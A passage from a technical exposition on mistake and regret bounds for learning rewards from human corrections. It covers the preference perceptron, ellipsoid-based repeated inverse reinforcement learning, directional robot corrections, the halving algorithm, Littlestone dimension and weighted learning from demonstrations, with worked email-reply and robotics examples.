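With R = 1, |w*| = 1 and ε = 0.1, there are at most 400 corrections, however many emails arrive. This is the same as the perceptron's bound for difference vectors of length up to 2 and a margin of 0.1, because ε now takes the place of the margin. Measuring reward in different units doesn't change the bound, since it multiplies |w*| and ε by the same factor.

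The count covers only the drafts that the shopkeeper corrects, but we can use α to bound how far the others fall short of the best reply. Suppose her feedback is strictly α-informative and she returns her version exactly when it is better than the draft by at least ε. Whenever a draft falls short of the best reply by ε/α or more, her version gains at least ε, so she returns it. The number of such drafts is therefore also at most 4R²|w*|²/ε², which is a mistake bound with a tolerance of ε/α. If α = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, at most 400 drafts fall short of the best reply by 0.2 or more.

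If improvements may shrink towards zero, the number of corrections has no finite bound. In the earlier example of a threshold θ on a line, an adversary could make the program wrong every time. A wrong reply to an email of severity x adds regret of |x − θ|, which is at most 1/2 for the first email, 1/4 for the second, 1/8 for the third, and so on. The corrections never end, but total regret is at most 1, so average regret goes to zero. If the shopkeeper ignored improvements smaller than 0.01, she would make at most six corrections in this sequence.

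Corrections with tiny gains also weaken the guarantee for those with large gains. If N of the M corrections gain at least ε, the proof gives only Nε ≤ 2R|w*|√M, and the right-hand side grows with every correction, however small its gain. A tiny gain in reward can come with a large change in features, which lengthens w as much as a correction with a large gain would. The learner can't filter out these corrections because it isn't given the size of the gain.

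We can allow for harmful corrections in the same way as for wrong clicks in the perceptron's bound. If S is the total amount by which corrections fall short of a gain of ε, then

M ≤ (2R|w*|/ε + √(S/ε))².

Here too, the bound keeps growing if harmful edits continue.

### Why the bounds can't improve in general

Shivaswamy and Joachims show that average regret can't fall faster than 1/√T in general, using a construction much like Kakade's for the perceptron. There are T inputs, and the feature vector of input t has a 1 in position t and zeros elsewhere. Each input has two possible outputs, +1 and −1, and an output's features are the input's features multiplied by the output. After the learner has made all its choices, the adversary sets weight t to 1/√T, with the sign opposite to the learner's choice on input t. The resulting weight vector w* has length 1, and every choice has a regret of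 2/√T.

This construction has only two outputs, so a correction that improves the output is also the best one, and α = 1. The average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound for R = |w*| = 1. The bound on the number of corrections is also tight, because each correction gains ε = 2/√T and 4/ε² = T.

The construction needs as many features as rounds, and it doesn't show whether the factor 1/α is necessary. With a fixed number of features, faster rates are possible for some measures of loss. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2015) give a slower-running algorithm for strongly convex losses, which penalise large shortfalls more than proportionally. Under strictly α-informative feedback, its average loss approaches the minimum at a rate of log T/T, but the bound grows in proportion to the number of features. Another variant similar to Winnow has a regret bound that grows only logarithmically with the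 number of features.

Updating only once every k rounds makes the regret bound √k times as large, apart from the slack term. During a batch the weights don't change, so the program may repeat one fault k times and collect k corrections that all point the same way. Their sum can have length 2Rk, so |w|² can grow by 4R²k² per batch, where k separate updates would have added at most 4R²k. Reaching the same average regret can then take k times as many rounds. By the same argument, the correction count can also grow by a factor of k, so a program that collects 20 corrections before each update could need 8,000 instead of 400. Shivaswamy and Joachims found in their experiments that batches slowed learning much less than this.

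### Do people's reactions improve the output?

The theory assumes that people's responses are usually improvements. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested this on records from an earlier study in which 16 undergraduates used Google to answer ten questions each. The students often rephrased their searches, averaging 2.2 queries and 1.8 clicks per question. The researchers took the first list of results for each question and moved everything the student had clicked, including results from later queries, to the top. Five assessors had independently ranked the results by relevance, so the researchers could compare the two lists on a standard measure that gives more weight to the top positions.

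The inferred list was better on about 60% of queries, worse on about 10% and equally good on the remaining 30%. Most ties arose because the student clicked only the top result or nothing, which left the list unchanged. Among lists that differed in quality, about six in seven were improvements. Some students unknowingly received the top ten results in reverse order or with the first two swapped, and their clicks were also informative.

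These results support the idea that corrections usually improve the output, but they don't establish a value of α or a minimum gain ε. If 10% of corrections are harmful, they could also matter a lot over a long run, depending on how much harm each one does.

The learning experiments in the same paper used simulated users. In one, the preference perceptron ranked web pages from a public Yahoo data set, and the user returned rankings that met either α = 1 or α = 0.1. Regret was lower with α = 1, but by much less than the factor of ten in the bound, because a user who only has to recover a tenth of the loss often recovers more. In a film-recommendation test with a million ratings from 6,040 people, regret dropped substantially within tens of recommendations, even for moderate α.

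When the simulated users followed the actual relevance labels, which no linear reward fits perfectly, regret in the ranking task levelled off above zero, as the slack term predicts. Over most of the run, the perceptron still did better than a support vector machine (a standard large-margin method) retrained whenever the data had grown by 10%. The perceptron took about 30 minutes, compared with 20 hours for the support vector machine. *Online Learning with Preference Feedback* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2011), an early workshop version, reported the same running times and attributed most of the 30 minutes to slow reading and writing of data.

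Tucker and colleagues later applied coactive learning to language models with up to 13 billion parameters. A second, specially trained model stood in for the person and supplied better replies, or in some runs rewrote only the last few tokens. In the noisy runs, it returned its best attempt even when that was worse than the learner's reply. The share of harmful corrections rose as the learner improved, to more than 35% in a summarising task and more than 45% in an assistant task. This is the difficulty with nearly perfect drafts described above, although the learner's reward kept rising. Tucker and colleagues' regret bound covers any reward model, but it replaces 2R|w*|√T with the learner's cumulative loss on the comparison pairs. They don't expect a closed formula for that loss in deep networks.

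### Teaching a robot arm

Jain, Sharma and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, used the preference perceptron to teach robots how to move objects. A robot may find several collision-free paths for a knife or a carton of eggs but lack the information that people want the knife kept away from them and the eggs kept low. Demonstrating an ideal movement with a many-jointed arm is hard, but improving a proposed one is easier. A person could click on a better path in a ranked list, or correct one point on the proposed path by pushing the arm by hand or moving the point on a screen.

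The reward was linear in features such as the arm's posture, the object's tilt and the object's distance from other objects. The tests covered 35 household tasks for the PR2 robot and 16 grocery-checkout tasks for the Baxter robot. Experts rated 3,400 paths from 1 to 5 for evaluation only. The table shows results for learners that started without training. Each score is the rating of the path the method ranked first, divided by the best available rating and averaged over 20 rounds of feedback.

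| Method | Grocery checkout | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Path planner without preferences | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hand-coded preferences | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Learner that treats each correction as the best path | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Preference perceptron | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The third method accumulated contradictory examples because the "best" path in one round could be worse than the correction in the next. The preference perceptron treats a correction only as an improvement on what the robot proposed.

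In a user study, five students trained Baxter and two trained PR2 on ten tasks each until they were satisfied with the top-ranked path. They needed about three clicks on a ranked list and two corrections of a point per task, and those using Baxter took 5.5 minutes on average. After about five corrections, the robot's paths were better than those of a system that was trained on the expert ratings and received no corrections on the new tasks. The Baxter users rated their own final results between 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5 on average, so they stopped correcting well before every path was ideal.

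Jain and colleagues adapt the regret proof to this system, assuming that the robot scores its own path higher than the person's. This holds when the person picks from the robot's ranked list. But a path corrected by hand may lie outside the sample that the robot scored, so it could score higher than the path the robot showed.

In *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback*, Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa (2021) had a programmed teacher correct a simulated car as it drove through simulated houses. The teacher intervened only when the car's choice was worse than its own by more than a set threshold, which they varied. The number of corrections levelled off over time. Lower thresholds led to more corrections and better driving, while at higher ones the car followed its path but no longer avoided the stairs and chairs. The car learned by gradient descent on a hinge loss, so the count derived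 above doesn't apply directly, but there is the same trade-off between fewer corrections and smaller errors.

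## Ruling out rewards after each correction

The preference perceptron adds each correction to its weights and keeps no other record of it. A learner can instead track all the rewards that agree with the corrections so far, and rule out more of them with each new one. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this idea to bound the number of mistakes an agent makes over a series of tasks. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring someone's reward from their behavior.

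### A fixed reward in changing tasks

In each round the agent receives a task and proposes a way to do it. If the proposal falls short of the best one by more than a tolerance ε, the round counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the best way. Otherwise she does nothing. She has to notice when a proposal isn't good enough, but she doesn't have to measure the shortfall. Amin and colleagues argue that a shortfall she fails to notice shouldn't count as a mistake.

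The agent should maximise the sum of two rewards. The first, θ*, is the person's own and stays the same in every task, but the agent doesn't know it. The second, R, is specific to the task, and the agent knows it. For example, a developer can easily write down a reward for parking a car in a narrow space, but may forget to penalise boxing in the neighbouring cars. Consideration for other drivers belongs to θ*, and it matters just as much when the next task is a motorway journey.

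Each option has a vector x of d features whose absolute values sum to at most 1, and each of the d weights in θ* lies between −1 and 1. If x* is the best option, the agent's loss is (θ* + R)·(x* − x). For the shopkeeper's program, an option is a draft. For a robot that takes many steps, an option is a policy, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The policy's features are the shares of time the robot spends in each situation, with later time counting for less. The mistake bound doesn't depend on the number of policies, which may be enormous.

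Suppose the shopkeeper's program has to chase an unpaid invoice. The features are friendliness and firmness, and the task reward is 0.2 per unit of firmness. The friendly draft has features (0.6, 0.2) and the firm one (0.1, 0.7). The program has no information about the shopkeeper's own reward yet, so it sets both of her weights to 0. It then scores the firm draft 0.14 and the friendly one 0.04, and proposes the firm one. Her actual weights are 0.8 and −0.2, which become 0.8 and 0 once we add the task reward, so the friendly draft is worth 0.48 and the firm one 0.08. The loss of 0.4 exceeds ε = 0.1, so she steps in and shows the friendly draft. The program concludes that she gives friendliness at least as much weight as firmness, which rules out half of the candidates.

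### The ellipsoid argument

With more features and more corrections, the shape of the set of remaining candidates becomes complicated. Amin and colleagues enclose the set in an ellipsoid, a stretched ball whose centre and volume are easy to compute. The first ellipsoid is the ball of radius √d, the smallest ball that contains every permitted weight vector. In each round, the agent uses the centre c as its guess and picks the option with the highest score under c + R. After a mistake, the agent computes z, the features of the demonstrated option minus those of its own option. It then keeps the half of the ellipsoid where (θ − c)·z ≥ 0 and encloses that half in the ellipsoid of smallest volume that contains it.

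The proof first shows that the true reward always stays inside. The agent scored its own option at least as high as the demonstrated one, so (c + R)·z ≤ 0. The round was a mistake, so (θ* + R)·z > ε. Subtracting the first inequality from the second removes the task reward and leaves

(θ* − c)·z > ε.

So θ* lies in the half that the agent keeps, at some distance from the cut.

After each mistake, the new ellipsoid has at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the volume of the old one, by a standard result from linear programming. For d = 10, this guarantees a reduction of only about 4.4%. The cut removes half of the old ellipsoid, but the new one covers the remaining half plus a lot of space outside it.

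Finally, the volume can't shrink below a fixed positive amount. Any θ the agent discards has (θ − c)·z < 0, so (θ* − θ)·z > ε. The absolute values of the entries of z sum to at most 2, so θ differs from θ* by more than ε/2 in at least one weight. The agent therefore keeps every permitted candidate within ε/2 of θ* in all weights. The set of these candidates contains a ball of radius ε/4, even if θ* is in a corner of the permitted range.

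The volume of a ball in d dimensions is proportional to its radius to the power d. Going from radius √d to radius ε/4 divides the volume by (4√d/ε)^d, and M mistakes can't shrink it by more than that. Taking natural logarithms gives M/(2(d+1)) ≤ d·log(4√d/ε), so

M ≤ 2d(d+1)·log(4√d/ε).

With ten features, this is about 1,065 mistakes for ε = 0.1 and about 1,571 for ε = 0.01. Each further decimal place of accuracy adds about 507 mistakes.

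The agent doesn't need to know ε, which only determines when the person steps in. The proof requires only that the demonstration beats the agent's option by more than ε, not that it is the best option. The same bound therefore covers the kind of improvements studied in coactive learning, if we count only corrections with a gain above ε and the agent ignores the rest.

The argument requires every demonstration to be correct, however. If the shopkeeper even once shows a draft that is worse than the program's, θ* can end up in the half that the agent discards. The new ellipsoid includes part of that half, so θ* may still be inside it, but the proof no longer guarantees this. The perceptron recovers more easily because later corrections can undo the effect of a wrong one.

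### Compared with the perceptron

The perceptron's bound grows with the inverse square of the margin and doesn't depend on the number of features. To compare the two methods, we can run a perceptron-style update on the same tasks. The agent picks the best option under w + R and, after a mistake, adds (ε/4)·z to w. The subtraction above gives (θ* − w)·z > ε, and z has length at most 2, so each mistake reduces the squared distance between w and θ* by at least ε²/4. It starts at |θ*|², so there are at most 4|θ*|²/ε² mistakes.

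| Features | ε | Ellipsoid bound | Perceptron-style bound, any permitted θ* | Perceptron-style bound, θ* of length at most 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1,065 | 4,000 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 1,571 | 400,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 14.3 million | 400,000 | 400 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 18.9 million | 40 million | 40,000 |

The ellipsoid method is far better when there are few features and the person is demanding. With thousands of features, as in a language model's activations, its guarantee is of little use unless ε is tiny.

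Some dependence on the number of features is unavoidable if θ* can be anywhere in the permitted range. Amin and colleagues prove that an adversary can force any agent, even one that randomises, to make a number of mistakes proportional to d·log(1/ε). The adversary plays the threshold-on-a-line game once for each feature. It draws every weight at random between −1 and 1 and offers the agent two options, one with no features and one with only feature j. The agent must decide whether θ*(j) + R(j) is positive. After each pass through all d features, the adversary adjusts the task reward so that the remaining interval for each weight is centred on the point where the two options tie. The agent is therefore always close to guessing, and each interval roughly halves per pass until it is about as narrow as ε. With d = 10, the proof guarantees an average of at least 5 mistakes for ε = 0.1 and 12.5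 for ε = 0.01.

This leaves a large gap to 1,065 and 1,571, mostly because of the ellipsoids. Suppose the agent instead keeps the exact set of remaining candidates and guesses the set's centre of gravity. By a classical result of Grünbaum's, any cut through that point leaves at most about 63% of the volume, whatever the dimension. The rest of the proof still works and gives a bound of about 2.2·d·log(4/ε), or 80 mistakes for ε = 0.1 and 130 for ε = 0.01. This matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. However, computing the exact centre of gravity is intractable in high dimensions, so in practice the agent has to estimate it by sampling.

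### When the agent chooses the tasks, and when the person shows a single run

If the agent may design its own tasks, it needs only about log(1/ε) demonstrations to find every weight to within ε, however many states there are. Amin and colleagues construct a world in which the agent can either stay where it is or move to a reference state with reward 0. The best policy stays in a state if θ* + R is positive there and leaves if it is negative. Each demonstration therefore shows the sign of θ* + R in every state, and the agent can run a binary search on all the states in parallel by changing R. Four demonstrations are enough for an accuracy of 0.1 and seven for 0.01. Each demonstration takes a lot of work, though, because the person has to show what to do in every state. With a thousand states, seven demonstrations require about 7,000 choices between staying and leaving.

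The bounds so far also assume that the person reveals her whole policy, or at least how much time it spends in each state on average. In practice she would show a single run, which depends partly on chance and might not reach the state where the agent went wrong. Amin and colleagues therefore let her check the agent's individual actions and start her demonstration from the state where the agent chose badly. Because one run is noisy, the agent waits for a batch of mistakes, averages the demonstrations and makes one cut. The batch size grows as 1/ε², so the total bound becomes roughly d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors, and holds only with high probability. Its dependence on the tolerance ε is no longer better than the perceptron's.

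### Few mistakes without the true reward

A mistake bound doesn't imply that the agent ever learns θ*. If every task is the same, the agent can copy the first demonstration and never err again, even though infinitely many rewards would explain that demonstration. If no two drafts ever differ in whether they offer a refund, the shopkeeper's corrections contain no information about her weight on refunds, and the program's guess at that weight could stay badly wrong without causing a mistake.

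Amin and colleagues prove a link in the other direction. If no possible task could make the agent err, its guess is within ε of θ* in every weight. To see why, suppose that its guess for one weight is off by more than ε. A task whose reward exactly cancels the agent's guess makes all options look equal to the agent. If that task offers a choice between the feature with that weight and nothing, one of the two options is worse by more than ε, and the agent may pick it. But when the agent doesn't choose the tasks, it may never face this one.

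Letting the agent choose the task rewards in a fixed environment helps only if the available options vary in every direction. Amin and colleagues measure this variation with a diversity score, and their guarantee on the accuracy of the weights gets worse in inverse proportion to it. (A constant added to the reward of every state always stays unidentified, but it is as harmless here as it is with comparison pairs.)

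Once the agent has identified θ*, the person can stop checking its work, but if she has only a mistake bound, she has to keep checking.

### Corrections that give only a direction

*Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) narrows the set of candidate rewards using only the direction of each correction, such as a push to the left. The robot minimises a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed. The cost is a weighted sum of features with unknown weights θ*, plus a known term for reaching the target. The robot plans a movement with its current weights, and the person presses a key when she wants it to go up, down or sideways. The correction must point towards lower true cost, meaning that it makes an angle of less than 90° with the direction of steepest descent. Half of all possible directions satisfy this. If the size of the correction counted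 too, a correction in the right direction could overshoot, and the permitted sizes would shrink as the robot approached the desired movement.

For a given movement, the slope of the cost is linear in the weights. The condition that a push leads downhill under θ* is therefore a linear inequality, which puts θ* on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary passes through the robot's current weights, because the planned movement is optimal for them and so the slope is zero under those weights. The robot sets its weights to the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set, so that every push removes a good share of the candidates. With r weights, each cut then leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/r of the volume.

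In one participant's game, the weight on height started at 0, the middle of its range from −8 to 8. Two upward pushes moved it to −3.99, and a downward push then moved it back to −1.89, much as in a binary search.

If all weights start between −R and R, the volume falls to (2ε)^r, the volume of a cube with sides of 2ε, after at most

K = r·log(R/ε) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

corrections. (Here R is a limit on the weights, and ε is a measure of size that the user chooses.) For a simulated robot arm with five weights, this gives K = 83.

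This is weaker than a mistake bound. A small volume doesn't guarantee that the guess is close to θ*. With two weights and ε = 0.1, for instance, a strip 10 units long and 0.004 wide meets the volume condition. The theorem also doesn't imply that the person will be satisfied after K corrections. In the argument of Amin and colleagues, the tolerance keeps a ball of candidates around θ* from being ruled out, which is why the mistakes stop. Jin and colleagues accept corrections with arbitrarily small gains, so K determines when the robot stops learning but doesn't limit the number of faults.

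They tested the method with 17 volunteers from an engineering college. In one simulated game, the volunteers taught a robot arm to reach around an obstacle, and in the other they taught a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) to fly through a gate. The robots had no information about the obstacles. Each person played five rounds of each game with this method and five with an update like that of Jain and colleagues, in which the size of the correction matters. A round failed if the arm still couldn't do the task after 20 corrections, or the quadrotor after 15.

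| Game | What counts | Success rate | Corrections per successful round | Failed rounds before steady success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm | Direction only | 98% | 3.7 | 0 |
| Robot arm | Direction and size | 80% | 11.2 | 0.8 |
| Quadrotor | Direction only | 94% | 3.3 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | Direction and size | 82% | 12.2 | 0.2 |

All differences except the one in the quadrotor's early failures were statistically significant. The comparison depends somewhat on the keyboard, since the person set the size of a correction by how long they held a key, which may be harder to control than a push by hand.

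Jin and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor, in a single run with one novice who had practised in the simulated game. The novice corrected it once on each of the first three flights, and on the fourth it passed through the gate and landed on the target. The third flight ended in an emergency stop near a pillar, but the correction came just before the stop and still counted.

People needed so few corrections because a round ended as soon as the robot did the task, usually long before it had learned the right weights. In simulation, the movement converged after about 10 corrections and the weights after about 20. The rival method sometimes settled on the wrong weights, but its movement and true cost were as good as with the right ones. It had therefore succeeded as measured by mistakes, even though it had not identified the reward.

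### A limit on corrections, and rewards outside the class

Later work by some of the same researchers does limit the number of corrections. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, apply the method to safety constraints instead of rewards. They assume that the weights acceptable to the person include a whole ball of some radius ρ, and that her corrections are right for every weight vector in that ball. No cut can then remove any part of the ball, so the volume can't fall below that of the ball. If the initial box of candidates contains the ball, the robot must reach acceptable weights within

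K = log(volume of the box / volume of the ball) / (−log(1 − 1/r))

corrections, rounded up. In practice nobody knows ρ, so the user has to guess a value that is small enough.

In a simulated pendulum task, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, while a method that treated each correction as an exact gradient needed about 240. Fifteen people then taught a simulated drone and a simulated arm. They succeeded 89% of the time in both games, with about 16 corrections per success. With a real arm that had to pour water while moving, they succeeded in 84% of trials and needed about seven corrections. Wrong corrections were the main cause of failure, as expected with a method that permanently discards candidates.

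The drone is also an example of success without identification. All its targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected it near the top edge, and it learned a safety boundary that was accurate only there. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if someone places a target below the gate.

They also look for signs that the initial box contains no acceptable weights. They prove that, in that case, the remaining set shrinks towards the edge of the box as the corrections continue without end. Their practical test checks after K − 1 corrections whether the guess is very close to the edge. When they used too small a box for the pendulum, the algorithm stopped after seven corrections, with its guess moving steadily towards the edge. However, the theorem holds only in the limit, and acceptable weights near the edge could cause a false alarm.

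The person may also care about something for which the robot has no feature. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, Bobu and Bajcsy (2018) observe that such a correction looks irrelevant to the robot because it is a poor way of achieving any goal the robot considers possible. Their robot estimates how relevant each correction is and learns less from those that fit badly. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) describes a robot that carries a coffee mug and considers only the mug's distance from the table. If someone turns the mug upright, a standard learner changes its weight on distance, even though the person didn't mean to correct that. A robot that estimates relevance has low confidence in its explanation of the push and changes the weight much less, but it still doesn't learn to keep the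 mug upright.

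## A finite list of candidate rewards

Each finite mistake bound so far has relied on a margin, a minimum gain or a tolerance to stop an adversary from asking about ever smaller differences. If the true reward is on a finite list of candidates, the learner needs none of these, because it can choose its predictions so that each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining candidates.

### The halving algorithm

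For each pair of drafts, the halving algorithm counts how many of the remaining candidates score each draft higher, and it shows the draft with the larger count. If the shopkeeper prefers the other draft, the algorithm discards every candidate that scored the shown draft higher. This removes at least half of the remaining candidates, assuming that none of them scores two drafts equally. The true reward always scores the shopkeeper's preferred draft higher, so it stays on the list. Starting from N candidates, at most N/2^M are left after M mistakes, and at least one must be left, so M ≤ log₂ N.

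If the shopkeeper's threshold for an apology is one of the 100 values 0.01, 0.02, …, 1.00, the program makes at most six mistakes, even if emails have severities arbitrarily close to the threshold. If the threshold can be any 16-bit number, there are 65,536 candidates, and the program makes at most 16 mistakes. The adversary that forced endless mistakes on a line needed a threshold of unlimited precision.

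### Mistake trees

The halving algorithm can make far fewer mistakes than the length of the list suggests. In an example adapted from Kanade, each email is about one of 1,000 topics, and the shopkeeper wants an apology for just one of them. With 1,000 candidates the bound is nine mistakes, but the halving algorithm makes only one. It sends replies without an apology until that topic comes up, and the shopkeeper's correction then identifies it. If one email can mention many topics, an adversary can force all nine mistakes.

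Littlestone dimension captures this difference. Suppose severity is a whole number, and the shopkeeper's threshold θ is 1, 2, 3 or 4. An adversary can plan two emails in advance, choosing the second according to the answer to the first:

| First email | Preferred reply | Second email | Preferred reply | Candidate that fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity 2 | Apology | Severity 1 | Apology | θ = 1 |
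| Severity 2 | Apology | Severity 1 | Plain | θ = 2 |
| Severity 2 | Plain | Severity 3 | Apology | θ = 3 |
| Severity 2 | Plain | Severity 3 | Plain | θ = 4 |

This plan is a tree of depth 2, and every path through it has a candidate that agrees with all the answers, so the adversary can declare the program wrong twice, whatever the program predicts. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest such tree. It is at most log₂ N, because a tree of depth d has 2^d paths and each needs its own candidate. In the example with one topic per email, the dimension is 1, because an apology as the first answer leaves only one candidate.

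*How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* (2026) credits Littlestone with proving that this depth is the best mistake bound a deterministic learner can guarantee. The Standard Optimal Algorithm achieves this bound. For each draft, it computes the dimension of the candidates that would remain if that draft were the right one, then shows the draft whose candidates have the larger dimension. The two groups can't both have the same dimension as the whole list, because joining their trees under the current email would make a deeper tree. Every mistake therefore lowers the dimension.

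Counting the candidates sometimes gives a bound close to the exact one. If the shopkeeper wants an apology only within some range of severities on a 100-point scale, there are 5,050 possible ranges. Counting them gives a bound of 12 mistakes, and the exact formula in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?* gives 11.

The dimension also applies to infinite lists. It is still 1 with infinitely many topics and one topic per email. It is infinite for thresholds on a line, but a margin makes it finite by restricting which emails the adversary can send. A finite list of thresholds also makes the dimension finite, by restricting which thresholds the adversary can claim.

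### Correct answers without a verdict

The halving algorithm requires feedback on which draft was right. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops this requirement. Its learner answers a question and then receives one correct answer. Many answers may be correct, and nobody tells the learner whether its own was one of them. For example, the shopkeeper might write her own reply without looking at the program's.

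Each candidate reward r assigns an answer either 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). The list R contains |R| candidates, including the true reward. A mistake is an answer to which the true reward assigns 0.

Majority voting works badly here. Suppose there are two possible replies, plain and apology, and the shopkeeper accepts only the apology. Besides the correct candidate, there are 1,000 others that accept the plain reply to every email. Each of these also accepts the apology on all but one of 500 topics, and each topic has two candidates that reject it. On the first topic, 1,000 candidates accept the plain reply and 999 accept the apology, so the program sends the plain reply. The shopkeeper's apology then rules out only two candidates. The same thing happens on every other topic, so the program makes 500 mistakes with 1,001 candidates.

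Joshi and colleagues fix this with weights. Every candidate starts with a weight of 1, and the program gives the answer whose accepting candidates have the largest total weight. When it sees the demonstration, it changes the weights as follows:

| Candidate's verdict on the demonstration | Candidate's verdict on the program's answer | New weight |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects | Either | 0 |
| Accepts | Accepts | Unchanged |
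| Accepts | Rejects | Doubled |

For the proof, let A be the total weight of the candidates that accept both answers, B the weight of those that accept only the demonstration, and C the weight of those that accept only the program's answer. The program chose the answer with the most weight, so A + C ≥ A + B, which means B ≤ C. The new total weight is A + 2B, which is at most A + B + C, so the total never rises above its starting value of |R|.

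The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never drops to zero, and each mistake doubles it. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the total. Therefore

M ≤ log₂ |R|.

With the 1,001 candidates above, this bound is nine, but the program makes at most two mistakes. By the third topic, the true reward's weight has reached 4, which is enough to make the program choose the apology.

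Because the program gets no signal when it makes a mistake, it also updates in rounds without one, doubling the weight of candidates that reject its answer even if the answer was fine. Joshi and colleagues don't bound these updates, but a bound follows from B ≤ C. If any weight doubles, B is positive, so C is positive too and at least one candidate's weight drops to zero. Every update therefore removes a candidate, and there are at most |R| − 1 updates. The program can make that many without a single mistake. If the true reward accepts everything, all the program's answers are correct, but the demonstrations may still rule out the other candidates one at a time. Kanade's method of making a learner conservative doesn't help, because it requires knowing which rounds were mistakes.

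For some lists, no learner can guarantee fewer than log₂ |R| mistakes. One such list covers d questions with two possible answers each, and contains all 2^d ways of marking one answer per question as correct. Earlier demonstrations give no information about the next question, so an adversary can force d = log₂ |R| mistakes. *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* (2026) uses almost the same list to show that, when the questions are random, the number of demonstrations needed also grows with the logarithm of the list's length.

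The guarantee doesn't require the program to imitate the shopkeeper, and Joshi and colleagues show that imitation can go badly wrong. Suppose one candidate accepts 100 replies to a certain email and another accepts 101. The two lists share only one reply, which the shopkeeper always sends. A program that models her as picking at random among acceptable replies will favor the shorter list, because it gives the shared reply a probability of 1/100 rather than 1/101. If the longer list is the true one, a program that then picks at random from the shorter list is wrong 99% of the time, however many demonstrations it gets. The weighting rule sends the shared reply from the start, because both candidates accept it.

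If the program may show k drafts per round, and a round counts as a mistake only when no draft is acceptable, a variant of the rule lowers the bound to the base-(k + 1) logarithm of |R|. With two drafts and 1,001 candidates, the bound is six mistakes instead of nine.

### Imperfect demonstrations and endless lists

With the basic rule, a single bad demonstration can remove the true reward for good. Joshi and colleagues therefore also give a softer rule, which covers rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. It multiplies a candidate's weight by (1 + γ)^a · (1 − γ)^b, where a is how far the program's answer falls short of the best answer according to that candidate, and b is the same for the demonstration. (Here γ is a step size, not a margin.) The total weight still never rises, and this leads to

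program's total shortfall ≤ (1 + 2γ) · demonstrator's total shortfall + (log₂ |R|)/γ.

Joshi and colleagues state this bound for every γ below 1, but one inequality in the proof fails when γ is close to 1. *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* restates the result for γ up to 3/4, where it holds. With γ = 1/2, 1,001 candidates and ten unacceptable replies from the shopkeeper, the program makes at most 39 mistakes. If she keeps sending unacceptable replies in 1% of rounds, the bound limits the program's long-run error rate to about 2%. A smaller γ brings this limit closer to 1% but increases the bound's other term.

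*Mistake-Bounded Language Generation* applies the weighting rule to a game about producing valid text. Each candidate is a language, an infinite set of valid strings. In each round the program produces a string that it hasn't yet been shown, and an adversary then reveals a new string from the true language. This is learning from demonstrations if we treat the strings revealed so far as the question. The program makes at most log₂ N mistakes, where N is the number of candidate languages.

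As with the threshold program, the last mistake can come very late. If two languages share exactly a million strings, the program's only mistake may come in round 1,000,001. For finite lists, the weighting rule achieves both its mistake bound and the best possible guarantee on when the last mistake occurs.

The paper also extends the rule to infinite lists, for rewards as well as languages. Candidate number i gets a starting weight of 1/i², and the program considers the first 2^t candidates in round t. The starting weights add up to π²/6, so the doubling argument still works. If candidate i is the true one, the program makes at most 3 log₂ i + 0.72 mistakes, which is 30 for the 1,000th candidate. Another method, which favours early candidates, has a mistake bound of 1,998 in this case but a much better guarantee on when the last mistake happens. The paper proves that this trade-off is unavoidable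 for some lists. It leaves open whether some counterpart of Littlestone dimension gives the exact optimum for generating text.

### Seven billion parameters

A computer stores each parameter of a neural network with a fixed number of bits, so the network has a finite number of possible settings. Joshi and colleagues therefore take log₂ |R| to be roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter. A reward model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters has 2^112,000,000,000 possible settings, so the bound is 112 billion mistakes.

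This mistake bound needs no margin and holds against any adversary, provided that the true reward corresponds to one of the settings. But it is too large to be of any practical use, because a program that handled a million emails a day and got every one wrong would stay within it for about 300 years.

Different settings can compute the same reward, but removing these duplicates does little by itself. The units in a hidden layer of 10,000 can be in any order, for example, which takes only about 118,000 off the 112 billion. A stronger assumption about the true reward would help far more. If it differed from a known pre-trained network in at most 1,000 parameters, the list would be short enough for a bound of about 40,000 mistakes, though there is no obvious reason to expect this of a person's preferences. (Some bounds for deep networks rely on a margin instead of a count of settings.)

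The other obstacle is computation. A direct implementation of the weighting rule stores a weight for every candidate and evaluates every candidate in each round, so memory and running time grow in proportion to |R|. Two 16-bit parameters require 4.3 billion weights, and ten require about 10⁴⁸. For the large network, just writing down the number of weights would take about 34 billion digits. The program must also search all possible texts for the answer with the most weight behind it. The perceptron avoids this problem by storing only one number per feature. Joshi and colleagues hope that simpler heuristics can approximate their rule in practice, and they leave open which class of rewards to use for a language model.

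## Noisy comparisons, with questions asked only under uncertainty

The mistake bounds for the perceptron and the halving algorithm fail under the Bradley–Terry model, because some answers will be wrong however long the learner keeps asking. A learner can still ask enough questions to average out the noise, and then stop. Theorists can bound the number of queries this takes, but only with high probability, because an unlucky run of answers can mislead any learner.

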